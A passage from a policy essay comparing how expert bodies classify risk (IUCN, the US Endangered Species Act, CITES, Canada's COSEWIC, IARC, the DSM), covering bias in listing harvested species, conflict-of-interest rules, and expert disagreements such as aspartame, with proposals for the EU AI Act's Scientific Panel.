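Commercial fish are a harder case because managers often reduce a population on purpose. A highly productive tuna species may give its largest sustainable catch when its total weight is about 30 per cent of what it was before fishing began. If it fell to that level within three generations, the 70 per cent decline would make it Endangered even under A1, although the managers had intended the decline. Concerns about fished species raised at an IUCN congress in 1996 led to the review that produced today's criteria.

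IUCN replies that this should rarely happen. Criterion A covers only the last three generations, and most major fisheries are older than that. A stock fished sustainably for a long time should have a current decline of about zero. In a new fishery, the stock's decline should exceed the threshold for only a few years, until the stock settles at its target level.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint about false alarms, but the criteria can also make the opposite error and miss a depleted species. A fish that collapsed four generations ago and has stayed at 5 per cent of its former numbers also has a current decline of zero. IUCN accepts that A1 and A2 miss such species. It says they are not at high risk of extinction now, although they are more vulnerable to a new catastrophe, and some may qualify under other criteria. It has since added a separate assessment, the Green Status of Species,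 to show how depleted a species is compared with the more distant past. Anyone who still thinks a listing is wrong can petition IUCN. According to IUCN (2024), the committee that prepares the guidelines also rules on petitions.

### From science to law

IUCN tells its assessors to ignore a species' economic value and the cost of saving it. Governments have to consider both at some point, and the law can determine when.

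Under the US Endangered Species Act, the government considers costs only after it decides to list a species. The Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service must make the listing decision "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available", where "commercial data" means information about trade in the species. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982 to keep economic considerations out of the decision. The agency does consider costs when it chooses which land or water to designate as critical habitat. It may leave out an area if that would do more good than harm, unless the species would go extinct as a result. Since 1978, a committee of senior officials has also been able to exempt individual projects from some of the Act's restrictions.

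The US Endangered Species Act has no numerical thresholds. It defines an endangered species as one in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and a threatened species as one likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The agency responsible for listing interprets these words and makes the legal decision in the same step. An official who worries about the cost of a listing can't openly cite this as a reason but can demand stronger data, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the motive was cost or scientific doubt. Political appointees have also sometimes interfered with listing decisions.

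The member states of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a 1973 treaty, vote on which species to list. Appendix I bans nearly all international commercial trade in the species it lists, and Appendix II requires export permits. Members have agreed scientific criteria for both appendices, and their proposals often draw on the Red List. But a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the states that vote for or against it, and states can vote on any grounds. In 2010 Monaco proposed an Appendix I listing for Atlantic bluefin tuna, and members rejected it by 68 votes to 20. A state that loses a vote can also enter a reservation within 90 days, which exempts it from the new rules for that species.

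Canada separates the science from the decision more clearly than either. The Committee on the Status of Endangered Wildlife in Canada (COSEWIC), an independent scientific body, assesses species using a modified version of IUCN's criteria. The federal cabinet then makes the final decision on whether to add each one to the legal list under the Species at Risk Act of 2002. It can accept the assessment, decline to list the species, or send the assessment back to COSEWIC. If it does not list the species, it must publish its reasons.

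The official notices of these decisions show the gap. In one of them, the Government of Canada's *Species at Risk Act* (2007), the cabinet proposed not to list two fish, the Bering cisco and the black redhorse, and to send the ghost antler lichen back to COSEWIC. Another notice, the Government of Canada's *Species at Risk Act* (2009), predicted low to moderate costs from adding 12 threatened or endangered species, partly because many of them lived in small areas.

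### Which species did Canada refuse?

Because COSEWIC publishes its advice, researchers can compare it with the government's decisions. *Biases in legal listing under Canadian endangered species legislation* (Mooers, Prugh and colleagues, 2007) did so for all 186 species, subspecies and populations that COSEWIC had recommended since 2003 and on which the government had decided by August 2006. The government had listed 156 (84 per cent), refused 21 and sent nine back.

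| Group | Recommended | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reptiles and amphibians | 26 | 26 |
| Birds | 12 | 12 |
| Plants, mosses and lichens | 71 | 69 |
| Invertebrates | 19 | 17 |
| Freshwater fish | 17 | 13 |
| Marine mammals | 19 | 13 |
| Land mammals | 11 | 5 |
| Marine fish | 11 | 1 |

The government was much less likely to list species that people hunted or fished. Among fish and mammals, it listed 27 of the 29 that nobody harvested but only five of the 29 that people did harvest. The one marine fish it listed was the green sturgeon, which has no commercial fishery. The government also listed only five of 18 northern species, compared with 151 of 168 elsewhere, and none of the ten that lived in the territory of Nunavut.

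Mooers and colleagues blame the apparent reluctance of the federal fisheries department and the northern wildlife boards to take on the duties that come with a listing. They also blame the government's cost-benefit analyses, in which officials routinely estimated what fishers would lose but not what Canadians would gain from a recovery. Officials did these analyses before anyone had written a recovery plan, and no outside expert reviewed them.

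The Canadian government refused to add the porbeagle, a shark whose numbers had fallen by nearly 90 per cent, to its endangered species list. The fisheries department estimated that listing it would cost the industry between C$865,000 and C$1.82 million over 20 years. Even the higher figure is only about six cents per Canadian. The government itself said that only one or two fishers depended on the shark for their living, and that at worst eight jobs would be lost. Seven years after the refusal, CITES members voted to require export permits for the species.

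Harvested, marine and northern species overlap in the study, so simple comparisons cannot show which factor mattered most, and some groups are small. Two of the study's four authors, Marco Festa-Bianchet and Jeffrey Hutchings, also led COSEWIC at around that time, so they were partly complaining that the government had ignored their own committee. But the government's decisions are public, and the gap between 5 of 29 and 27 of 29 is far too large to be due to chance.

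Later work supports the finding. *Species Listing under Canada's Species at Risk Act* (2009) considered more possible explanations, including which authority was responsible for a species, and still found that harvested and northern species were less likely to be listed. More than a decade after the Act became law, birds, reptiles and plants remained more likely than other species to get legal protection, and fish and arthropods less likely. Unlisted fish were also twice as likely as other unlisted species to be threatened by people catching or using them.

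### Is a visible refusal better?

The advantage of Canada's system is that when the government refuses to protect a shark, COSEWIC's assessment that the species is at risk stays on the record. A similar study of American listings would be much harder because the agency there doesn't first receive a public recommendation from an independent committee.

The disadvantage is that a refused species gets no protection under the Act. Counting the 30 species may overstate the protection lost, because listing does not guarantee much. Of 221 listed species for which Canadian law required the government to identify critical habitat, it had fully done so for only 56. But listing does ban killing the animal, and for a fish that people catch, that is probably the most important protection.

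Researchers pointed out the bias against fish within five years of the Act, but publicity did not solve the problem, and the bias was still there a decade later. Requiring a government to give reasons apparently does not stop it from repeating the same ones. Mooers and colleagues recommended strict deadlines and outside review of the cost-benefit analyses, which would make weak reasons harder to defend.

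The EU's arrangement for AI models has features of both the American and the Canadian systems.

| System | Who assesses | Who decides | When costs come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Endangered Species Act | A federal agency | The same agency | After listing |
| Canada's Species at Risk Act | COSEWIC | The cabinet | Before listing |
| CITES | States that make proposals, with scientific advice | Member states, by a two-thirds vote | Whenever a state chooses |
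| EU AI Act | The Commission, with advice and alerts from the Scientific Panel | The Commission | Not among the criteria for designation |

The Commission resembles an American wildlife agency because it both classifies models and designates them. The Scientific Panel, like COSEWIC, is independent and doesn't have the final say. But COSEWIC gives every species it assesses a status, whereas the panel can only send alerts. If the panel sends no alert about a model and the Commission doesn't designate it, outsiders can't tell whether the panel thought the model was safe, failed to agree or never looked at it. Nobody could repeat the Canadian study in the EU, because there would be no list of recommendations to compare with the Commission's decisions.

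The EU could fix this fairly easily by having the panel publish a classification of each leading model and requiring the Commission to explain any departure from it. Canada's experience suggests also having the panel's classification take effect unless the Commission rejects it by a deadline. Under Canada's Act, the minister must follow COSEWIC's advice if the cabinet has not decided within nine months of receiving an assessment. But the Act sets no time limit for consultations before the cabinet formally receives the assessment, so the government can delay the start of the nine months. An EU deadline should therefore run from the day the panel publishes its classification.

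The Commission would also have less reason to refuse a designation than Canada's cabinet has to refuse a listing. Listing a fish as endangered in Canada makes it illegal to kill one without a permit, which can end a fishery. A company can normally keep selling a model after the Commission designates it. If a later law banned designated models, the Commission would face much the same pressure over a profitable model as the cabinet faces over a profitable fish.

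## Who may judge when most experts have ties to the industry?

The people who know most about a drug, a pesticide or an AI model have often worked for its maker, taken its research money or testified about it in court. These ties may bias their judgments, but a body that excludes them may lose their expertise. IARC keeps them out of the decision. For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association let them take part, but required them to disclose their ties and capped some of what companies could pay them.

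### How IARC keeps interested experts out of the decision

IARC follows WHO's definition, under which experts have a conflict of interest if they, their partner or their employer have a financial or other interest that could unduly influence their position. Cogliano and colleagues explain that this includes apparent conflicts, where the interest might not sway the expert but could lead others to doubt his or her objectivity. IARC can therefore exclude people without showing that they are biased.

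Everyone IARC considers inviting first fills in a WHO declaration form. According to IARC, the form covers jobs, consulting, pay for expert testimony, other financial interests, and research support for the expert or the expert's institution. It also covers non-financial interests, such as public statements on the subject. Cogliano's *Protecting the Scientific Integrity of the IARC Monographs* adds that jobs, consulting and research support count if they fall within the past four years or the expert expects them in future. Shares and patents count only if the expert holds them now.

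Some experts don't disclose all their financial ties. One told IARC, "I didn't disclose it because the money doesn't affect my views." Cogliano therefore recommends checking the funding notes in an expert's recent papers, searching the internet, and asking factual questions. Asking experts whether regulation "could" affect their research funding makes them judge their own conflicts. It works better to name the chemicals under review and ask about any income from companies whose products expose people to them.

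Before each meeting, IARC publishes a list of participants with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report omissions. For the meeting that began on 3 March 2026, IARC (2026) posted the list on 6 January with an address for such reports. Participants update their declarations of interests when they arrive in Lyon. Cogliano also describes an arrangement with The Lancet Oncology, whose editor reviews a separate set of declarations and prints any conflicts beside the meeting summary.

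When an expert has a conflict of interest, IARC looks for a comparable expert who doesn't. If nobody else has the same knowledge, it can bring in the first expert as an "invited specialist".

| Participant | Writes text | Joins the discussion | Takes part in the evaluation | Can chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on exposure | Yes | No | No |
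| Representative of a health agency | No | When a chair allows | No | No |
| Observer, for example from a company | No | When a chair allows | No | No |
| IARC staff | When a chair asks | Yes | Only to explain the rules | No |

An invited specialist from an oil company could explain how refineries measure their workers' exposure to benzene and even write that part of the volume, but could not summarise the studies of leukaemia among those workers or help to grade them.

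IARC applied the rule to a critic of industry in 2015, when it evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate. Christopher Portier had a part-time role with the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, so IARC made him an invited specialist and published the reason two months before the meeting. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, sent an observer. Critics later alleged that Portier also had contracts with law firms that were suing Monsanto. IARC (2018) replied that it knew of no such contract at the time, and that neither the 16 working group members nor Monsanto's observer had reported any undue influence by him.

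The lack of complaints is fairly weak evidence, because someone who speaks persuasively for a week can influence a decision without anyone feeling pressured. IARC limits this risk mainly by using invited specialists sparingly. The March 2026 meeting, on three industrial chemicals, had none.

### What the psychiatrists allowed

The fourth edition of the DSM did not disclose its panel members' financial ties to drug companies. After criticism, the American Psychiatric Association required disclosure for DSM-5 and limited each panel member to $10,000 a year in income from drug companies, such as consulting fees, and $50,000 in drug company shares.

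The policy had large gaps. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) points out that it exempted "unrestricted" research grants, which can be much bigger than $10,000. Members did not have to say how much they received. Companies pay doctors to give talks about their products through speakers' bureaus, and members could list these fees as "honoraria". No member reported belonging to a speakers' bureau. Cosgrove and Krimsky searched online for the 141 panel members and found that 15 per cent had disclosed elsewhere that they were on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

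The share of task force members with ties to the drug industry rose from 57 per cent for DSM-IV to 69 per cent for DSM-5. Ties were most common on panels for disorders that doctors treat first with drugs. Eight of the 12 members of the mood disorders panel had ties, as did 10 of the 12 on the psychotic disorders panel and all seven on the sleep disorders panel.

The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 percentage points on a task force of 29 people is only three or four members. Researchers may also have missed some of the earlier ties, since they had no declarations to consult for DSM-IV. But the new policy clearly did not reduce the number of experts with ties. Everyone on the sleep panel had them, so there was no independent member to object if a colleague proposed something that suited a drug company.

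*Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues, 2024) examined industry payments to the people who worked on the 2022 revision. It used Open Payments, a public database in which American drug and device companies now have to report their payments to doctors. Of the 168 people on the panels and task force, 92 were physicians based in the United States and so could appear in the database. Fifty-five of those 92 (60 per cent) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, totalling $14.2 million.

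BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* reports that about 70 per cent of that money was research funding, which the DSM-5 policy had exempted. The rest, about $4.3 million, averages roughly $19,000 a year for each recipient, nearly twice the DSM-5 limit. However, a few people may have received most of it, and three of the four years covered came before work on the revision began. Of the six US physicians on the task force, only two received any industry money, $196 and $793 over the four years.

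The Hospitalist reports that industry funding did not stop anyone from contributing to the 2022 edition of the manual, and that the Association did not publish the contributors' disclosures. Readers therefore had to wait for outside researchers to find the payments.

### Did the payments change the manual?

Neither study could show that ties to companies influenced the panels' decisions. Both counted ties but did not compare how members with and without them had voted or argued, information the Association does not publish. The concentration of ties on certain panels is also hard to interpret. Companies may have influenced the panels whose decisions affect drug sales, or they may have funded the leading researchers on disorders that drugs can treat, who were the obvious people to appoint.

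Evidence from elsewhere in medicine suggests that the concern is reasonable. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a review of doctors' finances, cites a study of clinical trials in which a financial tie between the lead researcher and a drug company was associated with 3.6 times the odds of a favourable result. The association could also arise because companies choose to fund the most promising drugs. A body that waits for proof of bias in its own panels will probably never get it, because it would have to know what the same people would have decided without the money.

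Both teams of researchers, writing twelve years apart, recommend much the same remedy. They say the Association should exclude people with industry ties from its panels unless it can't find anyone qualified without them. Experts with ties could advise the panels but have no say in the decision, a role very close to that of IARC's invited specialists.

Such a rule might exclude less expertise than people fear. In Davis and colleagues' data, 37 of the 92 physicians had received no reported payments of any kind, including meals, in four years. Those 37 might not cover every specialty, and they could have had ties that the database doesn't record. But there are clearly independent psychiatrists with enough standing to work on the manual.

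### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosing experts' interests is meant to let readers make allowances for them and to make the experts behave better. Experiments only partly support either idea.

Medical Xpress (2014) describes an experiment in which 97 pairs of people played an online game for gift cards. One player in each pair estimated the number of filled dots on a grid but could see only a small part of it. The other player, who was better informed, advised the first. The estimator earned more for an accurate answer, while the adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, much as a doctor might gain from prescribing too much.

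When advisers can't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosing it can make their advice worse. The psychologists suggest that some advisers feel disclosure entitles them to exaggerate, while others exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. But Sah and Loewenstein found in the 2014 experiments that disclosure helps when advisers can avoid the conflict. Those who knew they would have to reveal a conflict were more likely to turn it down so that they would have nothing to declare.

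Listeners don't always allow for a disclosed conflict of interest either. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like an accusation or denied the adviser a reward.

*Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, applied this research to the DSM. It warned that if panel members thought disclosure had dealt with their bias, their decisions might favour drug companies even more. This is possible but goes well beyond the experiments, which mostly involved one adviser and one person with little knowledge of the subject. On a panel, other specialists can challenge an exaggerated claim. Disclosure has reduced bias in some other experiments, for instance where advisers had a reputation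 to protect.

For a classification body, a more important weakness of disclosure seems to be that the people affected can't act on it, even when it is complete and honest. Someone who distrusts a financial adviser can find another, but a patient whose insurer requires a DSM diagnosis can't choose a manual written by other people. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* for resolving conflicts of interest instead of merely revealing them. Disclosure still helps whoever chooses the panel if it comes early enough to replace someone, which is how IARC uses it.

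### Interests that nobody pays for

Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, thought that critics of DSM-5 worried too much about drug money and that the bigger problem was intellectual. Experts who have spent their careers on a disorder see the patients whom doctors have missed and want to widen the definition to include them. They rarely see the people whom a wider definition would wrongly label as ill. Limiting consulting fees would not change this, and an expert can hold such views sincerely.

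Disclosure may not help here either. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found that specialists who told patients that doctors tend to favour their own specialty's treatment recommended that treatment more strongly than those who didn't.

At IARC, the equivalent worry is that scientists will favour their own studies. Some critics accused working group members of "careerism", and Wild and Cogliano defended them in *A plea on behalf of expert evaluation and the experts involved* (2011). Pearce and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no evidence for the charge. They added that a meeting usually covers several agents, so only a few members will have studied any given agent. IARC also has someone unconnected with a study lead the discussion of it.

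IARC's own rules say that working group members have generally published research on the agents under review. Erren (2011), in *IARC's plea for traditional 'expert' working groups*, thought IARC's defenders had not shown what mix of scientists would judge that research best. Pearce and colleagues' point about numbers also fails when a meeting covers a single agent, as the one on cannabis smoking did in November 2026. IARC could reduce the problem by appointing more experts in method, such as statisticians, who have never published on the agent.

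The glyphosate meeting shows that scientists don't always insist on their own results, though one case proves little about other scientists. Aaron Blair led a large American study of farmers, which had found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The working group, of which he was a member, gave more weight to other studies that had found a link. Monsanto's lawyers later questioned him for hours, and he testified that nothing they had shown him had changed his opinion.

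Expert witnesses are paid, and they also take a public position. A scientist who has sworn in court that a chemical causes cancer would find it awkward to vote the other way, and a finding by IARC can make such testimony more valuable. *IARC releases its priority evaluation list for 2025-2029*, an article by the American law firm Nelson Mullins, alleges that IARC has been lenient towards people who testify against companies. It says that a scientist who had testified for the plaintiff in a mobile phone case later joined the group on radiofrequency radiation, while IARC excluded another scientist because of ties to industry.

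The firm has companies among its clients, and its example is weaker than it sounds. A court ruled on that case in 2003 and the group met in 2011, so the testimony would fall outside a four-year limit. But the basic complaint is fair if IARC treats the two sides differently, because plaintiffs' lawyers pay for testimony just as companies do. IARC has since tightened its rules. Its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended that members do no paid work on the topic, including as expert witnesses, until the full volume is published, and IARC adopted the rule. Members may testify after publication.

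### Does exclusion waste expertise?

The American Chemistry Council, a chemical industry trade group, thinks IARC wrongly treats an expert's employer as a sign of bias. In *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*, it objects that IARC lets scientists from outside universities and research institutes attend only as observers. It argues that academics can be biased too, by ambition or by "white hat bias", the distortion of evidence for a cause people believe to be righteous.

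IARC accepts part of the trade group's complaint. Cogliano acknowledges that leaving out prominent experts can make an evaluation look scientifically weaker. His solution is the role of invited specialist, which the complaint overlooks. It lets the working group question a company's scientist for days, and protects that scientist from the suspicion of having improperly influenced the result.

The trade group is right that IARC handles financial interests more firmly than beliefs. The form asks about public positions, but IARC would lose most of its experts if it excluded everyone who has published a view on whether a chemical causes cancer. That is a reason to choose members who hold different views, as IARC says it tries to do, but not a reason to let people paid by a manufacturer vote. Some organisations appoint experts with opposing interests and hope that the interests will cancel out,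 but then the result depends on how many experts the organisers invite from each side.

A company's scientist may also know things that no journal has published. IARC loses little by keeping that scientist out of the vote, because its working groups rely on public evidence. AI assessors would lose much more by excluding company scientists.

### Who pays the people who assess AI?

The EU's Scientific Panel has the strictest independence rule of the three main expert bodies on AI. The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and Article 68 of the AI Act requires its members to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of interests. The UN panel relies more on disclosure. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report and control its content,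 while AI companies are among those who comment on drafts.

The EU rule is clear about employees but less clear about weaker ties. A professor may have no contract with an AI company but still run a laboratory on the company's grants or free computing. Someone who left a company three years ago may still own its shares. When the AI Office reads the declarations, it has to decide which of these ties matter. It should publish its reasoning so that it treats later applicants the same way.

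Such ties are common. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Both counts are several years old, and AI companies have since become far richer. The first also gives little indication of how many specialists in testing dangerous capabilities have ties, which someone choosing a panel would want to know.

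AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. A similar law could require AI developers to disclose the grants, fees, shares and free computing they give to outside researchers and evaluators. It would be cheap compared with most AI regulation, and panels would no longer have to rely on what members remember or choose to declare.

Evaluators can depend on a developer even if they take no fee. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but developers have given it free model access and computing credits. The British and American government institutes also need developers' agreement to get access to their models. An evaluator may worry that a harsh report will jeopardise access to the next model, and could soften the report slightly without anyone outside noticing.

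Industry funding has to be disclosed early. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had stopped it from saying so until about the time OpenAI announced a new model's score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. The score may have been sound, and Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the disclosure came too late for those mathematicians to decide whether to take part on those terms.

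### Shares and former employers

Shares are probably the most serious conflict of interest for anyone who classifies AI models. Many AI company employees receive part of their pay in shares, and a ruling that holds back the company's best model could cut the value of those shares. Shares may also give a company some power over former staff. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Nobody should classify a model while holding shares in its developer or in a close rival.

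Past employment is harder to set a rule for. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly have built its expertise so quickly otherwise. If applied to AI in December 2026, IARC's four-year limit would exclude anyone who had worked for a developer since ChatGPT came out, and so most people who have helped to build a modern frontier model. A shorter period, perhaps two years, would be a reasonable compromise if the person has sold any shares and stays out of decisions about the former employer. Moves from assessment to industry need a rule too, because an assessor who hopes to join a laboratory next year has an interest in pleasing it. WHO's definition already covers expected income.

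### Could company staff be invited specialists?

The role would work well for some tasks. An engineer from the developer could explain how the company trained a model, why a test failed to run, or what a safeguard is supposed to block. Assessors could question the engineer and then grade the evidence without the engineer in the room, which would be stricter than IARC's practice.

However, IARC's division of labour depends on public evidence. Its invited specialists comment on studies that the members have read for themselves. In AI, the developer often holds the main evidence, including the full test records and the most capable version of the model. If assessors know only what the company's engineer tells them, the engineer is in effect drafting the findings, even without a vote.

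The assessors would therefore need the records themselves and enough access to repeat the most important tests. The EU's AI Office has the powers to supply both. But only a few members of the Scientific Panel may read the evidence now. Everyone on the panel who votes on a model should be able to see it, under a duty of secrecy if necessary.

Engineers from rival companies could help assessors notice what a developer has left out, since they have probably run into the same problems. But they have interests of their own, and it isn't always obvious which ruling would serve them. A strict ruling could hurt a competitor this month and then apply to their own company's next model. Cogliano and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chemicals, where a decision about how one substance causes cancer can set a precedent for others that work similarly. Rivals' engineers should also be invited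 specialists, with the same right to speak and no vote.

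## What happens when the experts disagree?

Experts with no conflicts of interest can still interpret the same studies differently. IARC resolves these disputes by seeking broad agreement and publishes little about them. The American Psychiatric Association once put such a dispute to a vote of its whole membership.

### How broad is broad agreement?

IARC's rules require broad agreement rather than unanimity and let the chair poll the members, but they don't specify how large a majority counts as broad. A split of 24 to 1 clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether 14 to 11 does.

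Schachtman (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-aligned group hostile to IARC, complains that members vote in front of one another but outsiders never learn how each member voted. Voting in front of colleagues pressures doubters to join the majority, and the secrecy prevents anyone from holding that majority to account. The main example is a 1996 meeting on crystalline silica, a mineral found in sand and rock dust. One member, Corbett McDonald, wrote four years later that "a seemingly interminable debate" had ended "in a narrow vote" for Group 1.

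Schachtman concludes that IARC decides by bare majority. One meeting 30 years ago is weak evidence for that, and a later working group put silica in Group 1 again. But anyone who looked up silica in 1997 would have found it in the same group as tobacco smoke, with no indication that the experts had nearly decided otherwise. Outsiders know about the vote only because McDonald described it, before IARC tightened its confidentiality rules.

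### The split over aspartame

In June 2023, 25 scientists from 12 countries met in Lyon to classify aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. They found three studies that compared liver cancer rates among people who consumed different amounts of artificially sweetened drinks, and all three linked the drinks to liver cancer, either overall or in important subgroups. *The Curious Case of Aspartame* (2024), a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, points out that people who choose such drinks may also differ from other people in their diets and illnesses. The scientists could not rule out explanations like this and graded the human evidence as limited.

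The members disagreed about the animal studies. The Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, had fed aspartame to rats and mice and reported more tumours in both species and both sexes. Taken at face value, those results would meet IARC's standard for sufficient evidence.

Most of the group had serious doubts about how the institute had designed, interpreted and reported the studies. IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) explains that in two studies, which exposed animals before birth, the analysis ignored which pups were siblings. If a dose group contains ten litters of eight pups, a statistician who treats them as 80 unrelated animals may mistake the susceptibility of one or two litters for an effect of the sweetener. The majority also questioned some diagnoses of lymphoma and the interpretation of growths in the liver and lungs.

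A minority thought these problems made little difference and considered the animal evidence sufficient. Under IARC's table, that grade alone would have moved aspartame from Group 2B to Group 2A. The group also split over isoeugenol, a fragrance and flavouring it classified at the same meeting, but there the dissenters wanted the lower category.

| | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanisms | Group |
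|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, majority | Limited | Limited | Limited | 2B |
| Aspartame, minority | Limited | Sufficient | Limited | 2A |
| Isoeugenol, majority | Inadequate | Sufficient | Inadequate | 2B |
| Isoeugenol, minority | Inadequate | Limited | Inadequate | 3 |

IARC recorded both minority views but not how many people held them. Two years later, Landrigan, Straif and colleagues (2025), in *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies*, complained that the majority had barely explained its reasoning. The full monograph lists many tumours that aspartame caused in the animals, then dismisses the studies in what they call a superficial summary. They wanted it to discuss directly why the two sides differed.

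All eight authors sit on the scientific advisory board of the Ramazzini Institute, whose studies they were defending. One of them, Kurt Straif, used to run the Monographs programme. They also hint, without evidence, that something other than science guided the evaluation. But they make one specific point that deserves an answer. They say that in one of the rat studies, each dose group included at most one male and one female from any litter. If so, the objection about siblings is much weaker for that study. IARC does not appear to have replied.

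The majority may well have been right anyway. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a 2025 review, counts ten rodent cancer studies of aspartame. Seven followed standard laboratory rules and found no increase in tumours. The other three came from the Ramazzini Institute, which kept its animals until they died naturally, and old rodents develop many abnormalities whatever they eat. The working group also found faults in several of the negative studies. A fuller account of the disagreement would have let readers judge whether those faults were as serious as the problems with the Ramazzini studies.

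### The same sweetener, a different question

Two weeks after the Lyon meeting, another panel reviewed aspartame. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises the UN's food and health agencies, kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, the limit is 2,800 milligrams a day. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) equates this to 9 to 14 cans of diet drink, if each can contains 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame.

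IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" and JECFA's "safe within this limit" are compatible because they answer different questions. IARC asked how strong the evidence is that aspartame can cause cancer at all. JECFA asked whether people who stay within the limit are likely to come to harm. The two bodies read the human studies in much the same way, and they explain that where IARC wrote "limited", JECFA wrote "not convincing". JECFA also had doubts because the gut breaks aspartame down completely into three substances that ordinary foods also release, so none of it enters the bloodstream intact.

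The findings would conflict if someone showed that aspartame causes cancer at ordinary intakes. A French study of about 100,000 people found higher health risks at intakes 20 to 40 times below the limit. If aspartame caused the increase, the limit would be far too high. JECFA thought the studies could not rule out other causes, so it kept the limit unchanged until better studies were available.

According to IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024), three of the seven observers at the Lyon meeting then served on JECFA's committee, and IARC and JECFA shared the results of literature searches. This coordination was sensible, since it let them explain the difference together on the day they announced it. But it also means that JECFA's view is not a fully independent check on the Lyon majority.

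### Voting on an illness

In December 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove homosexuality from the DSM. Opponents led by the psychoanalyst Charles Socarides gathered enough signatures to force a membership ballot. Members upheld the decision in April 1974 by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Critics of psychiatry have cited the ballot ever since as proof that its diagnoses are political, arguing that doctors don't vote on whether diabetes is a disease.

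In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker showed experts the results of personality tests taken by 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, and the experts could not tell which men were gay. Many earlier claims that gay men were ill came from psychoanalysts who had met them as patients.

But no study could settle what makes a condition a disorder. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the proposal for the trustees, argued that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair how a person functions, and that homosexuality did neither. A psychoanalyst who thought any departure from "normal" development was a disorder could accept all of Hooker's results and still vote against the change. The decision to include homosexuality in the first edition, in 1952, rested on the same kind of value judgment, but the judgment was less visible then because the members were not asked.

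IARC's grades also involve such judgments, though smaller ones. Both sides in the aspartame dispute knew that the treated animals had more tumours, but they disagreed about how many flaws a study can have before it should no longer count as evidence. The answer depends partly on how much someone minds a false alarm.

A ballot of thousands was a bad way to decide. Most of the voters were not specialists in the subject. They were also open to campaigning, and a letter urging them to support the trustees did not mention that the National Gay Task Force had paid for it. If 1,023 members had voted the other way, they would have overturned the decision without any new evidence. But the ballot did show how divided the profession was. The trustees' 13 to 0 vote suggested that the question was settled, but 39 per cent of the members who took a side disagreed with them.

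### Silence and resignation

For DSM-5, by contrast, the Association had panel members sign agreements not to disclose their discussions, drafts or internal correspondence. Spitzer asked for the minutes of the task force's meetings, was refused, and made the dispute public in 2008. The Association said that confidentiality protected its intellectual property and let members speak freely. It later published draft criteria for comment, but not the arguments behind them.

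A member who lost an argument could either accept the result or leave. In 2012 John Livesley and Roel Verheul resigned from the group working on personality disorders. The group wanted to replace the old categories with a system that also rated patients' traits and how badly they functioned. Livesley and Verheul thought the proposal was far too complicated for clinicians and poorly supported by evidence, and said so publicly after leaving.

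That December the trustees kept the old categories in the main text and moved the new system to the section for further study. They had other advice as well, so the resignations may not have changed their decision. Resigning also removes critics from the group just as it makes its final choices. Outsiders learned that two people objected strongly enough to leave, but not how many of those who stayed had similar doubts.

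### An appeal over a monkey

The Red List has a formal appeals process, which IARC and the DSM lack. Challengers must first try to settle the matter with the specialists responsible for the assessment, and if that fails, they can petition IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee. Few cases reach a ruling, and the committee decided only one in 2023, according to IUCN.

In March 2022, IUCN listed the long-tailed macaque, a monkey widely used in laboratories, as Endangered. The National Association for Biomedical Research, an American group representing users of laboratory animals, filed a petition in 2023 and a longer one in February 2024.

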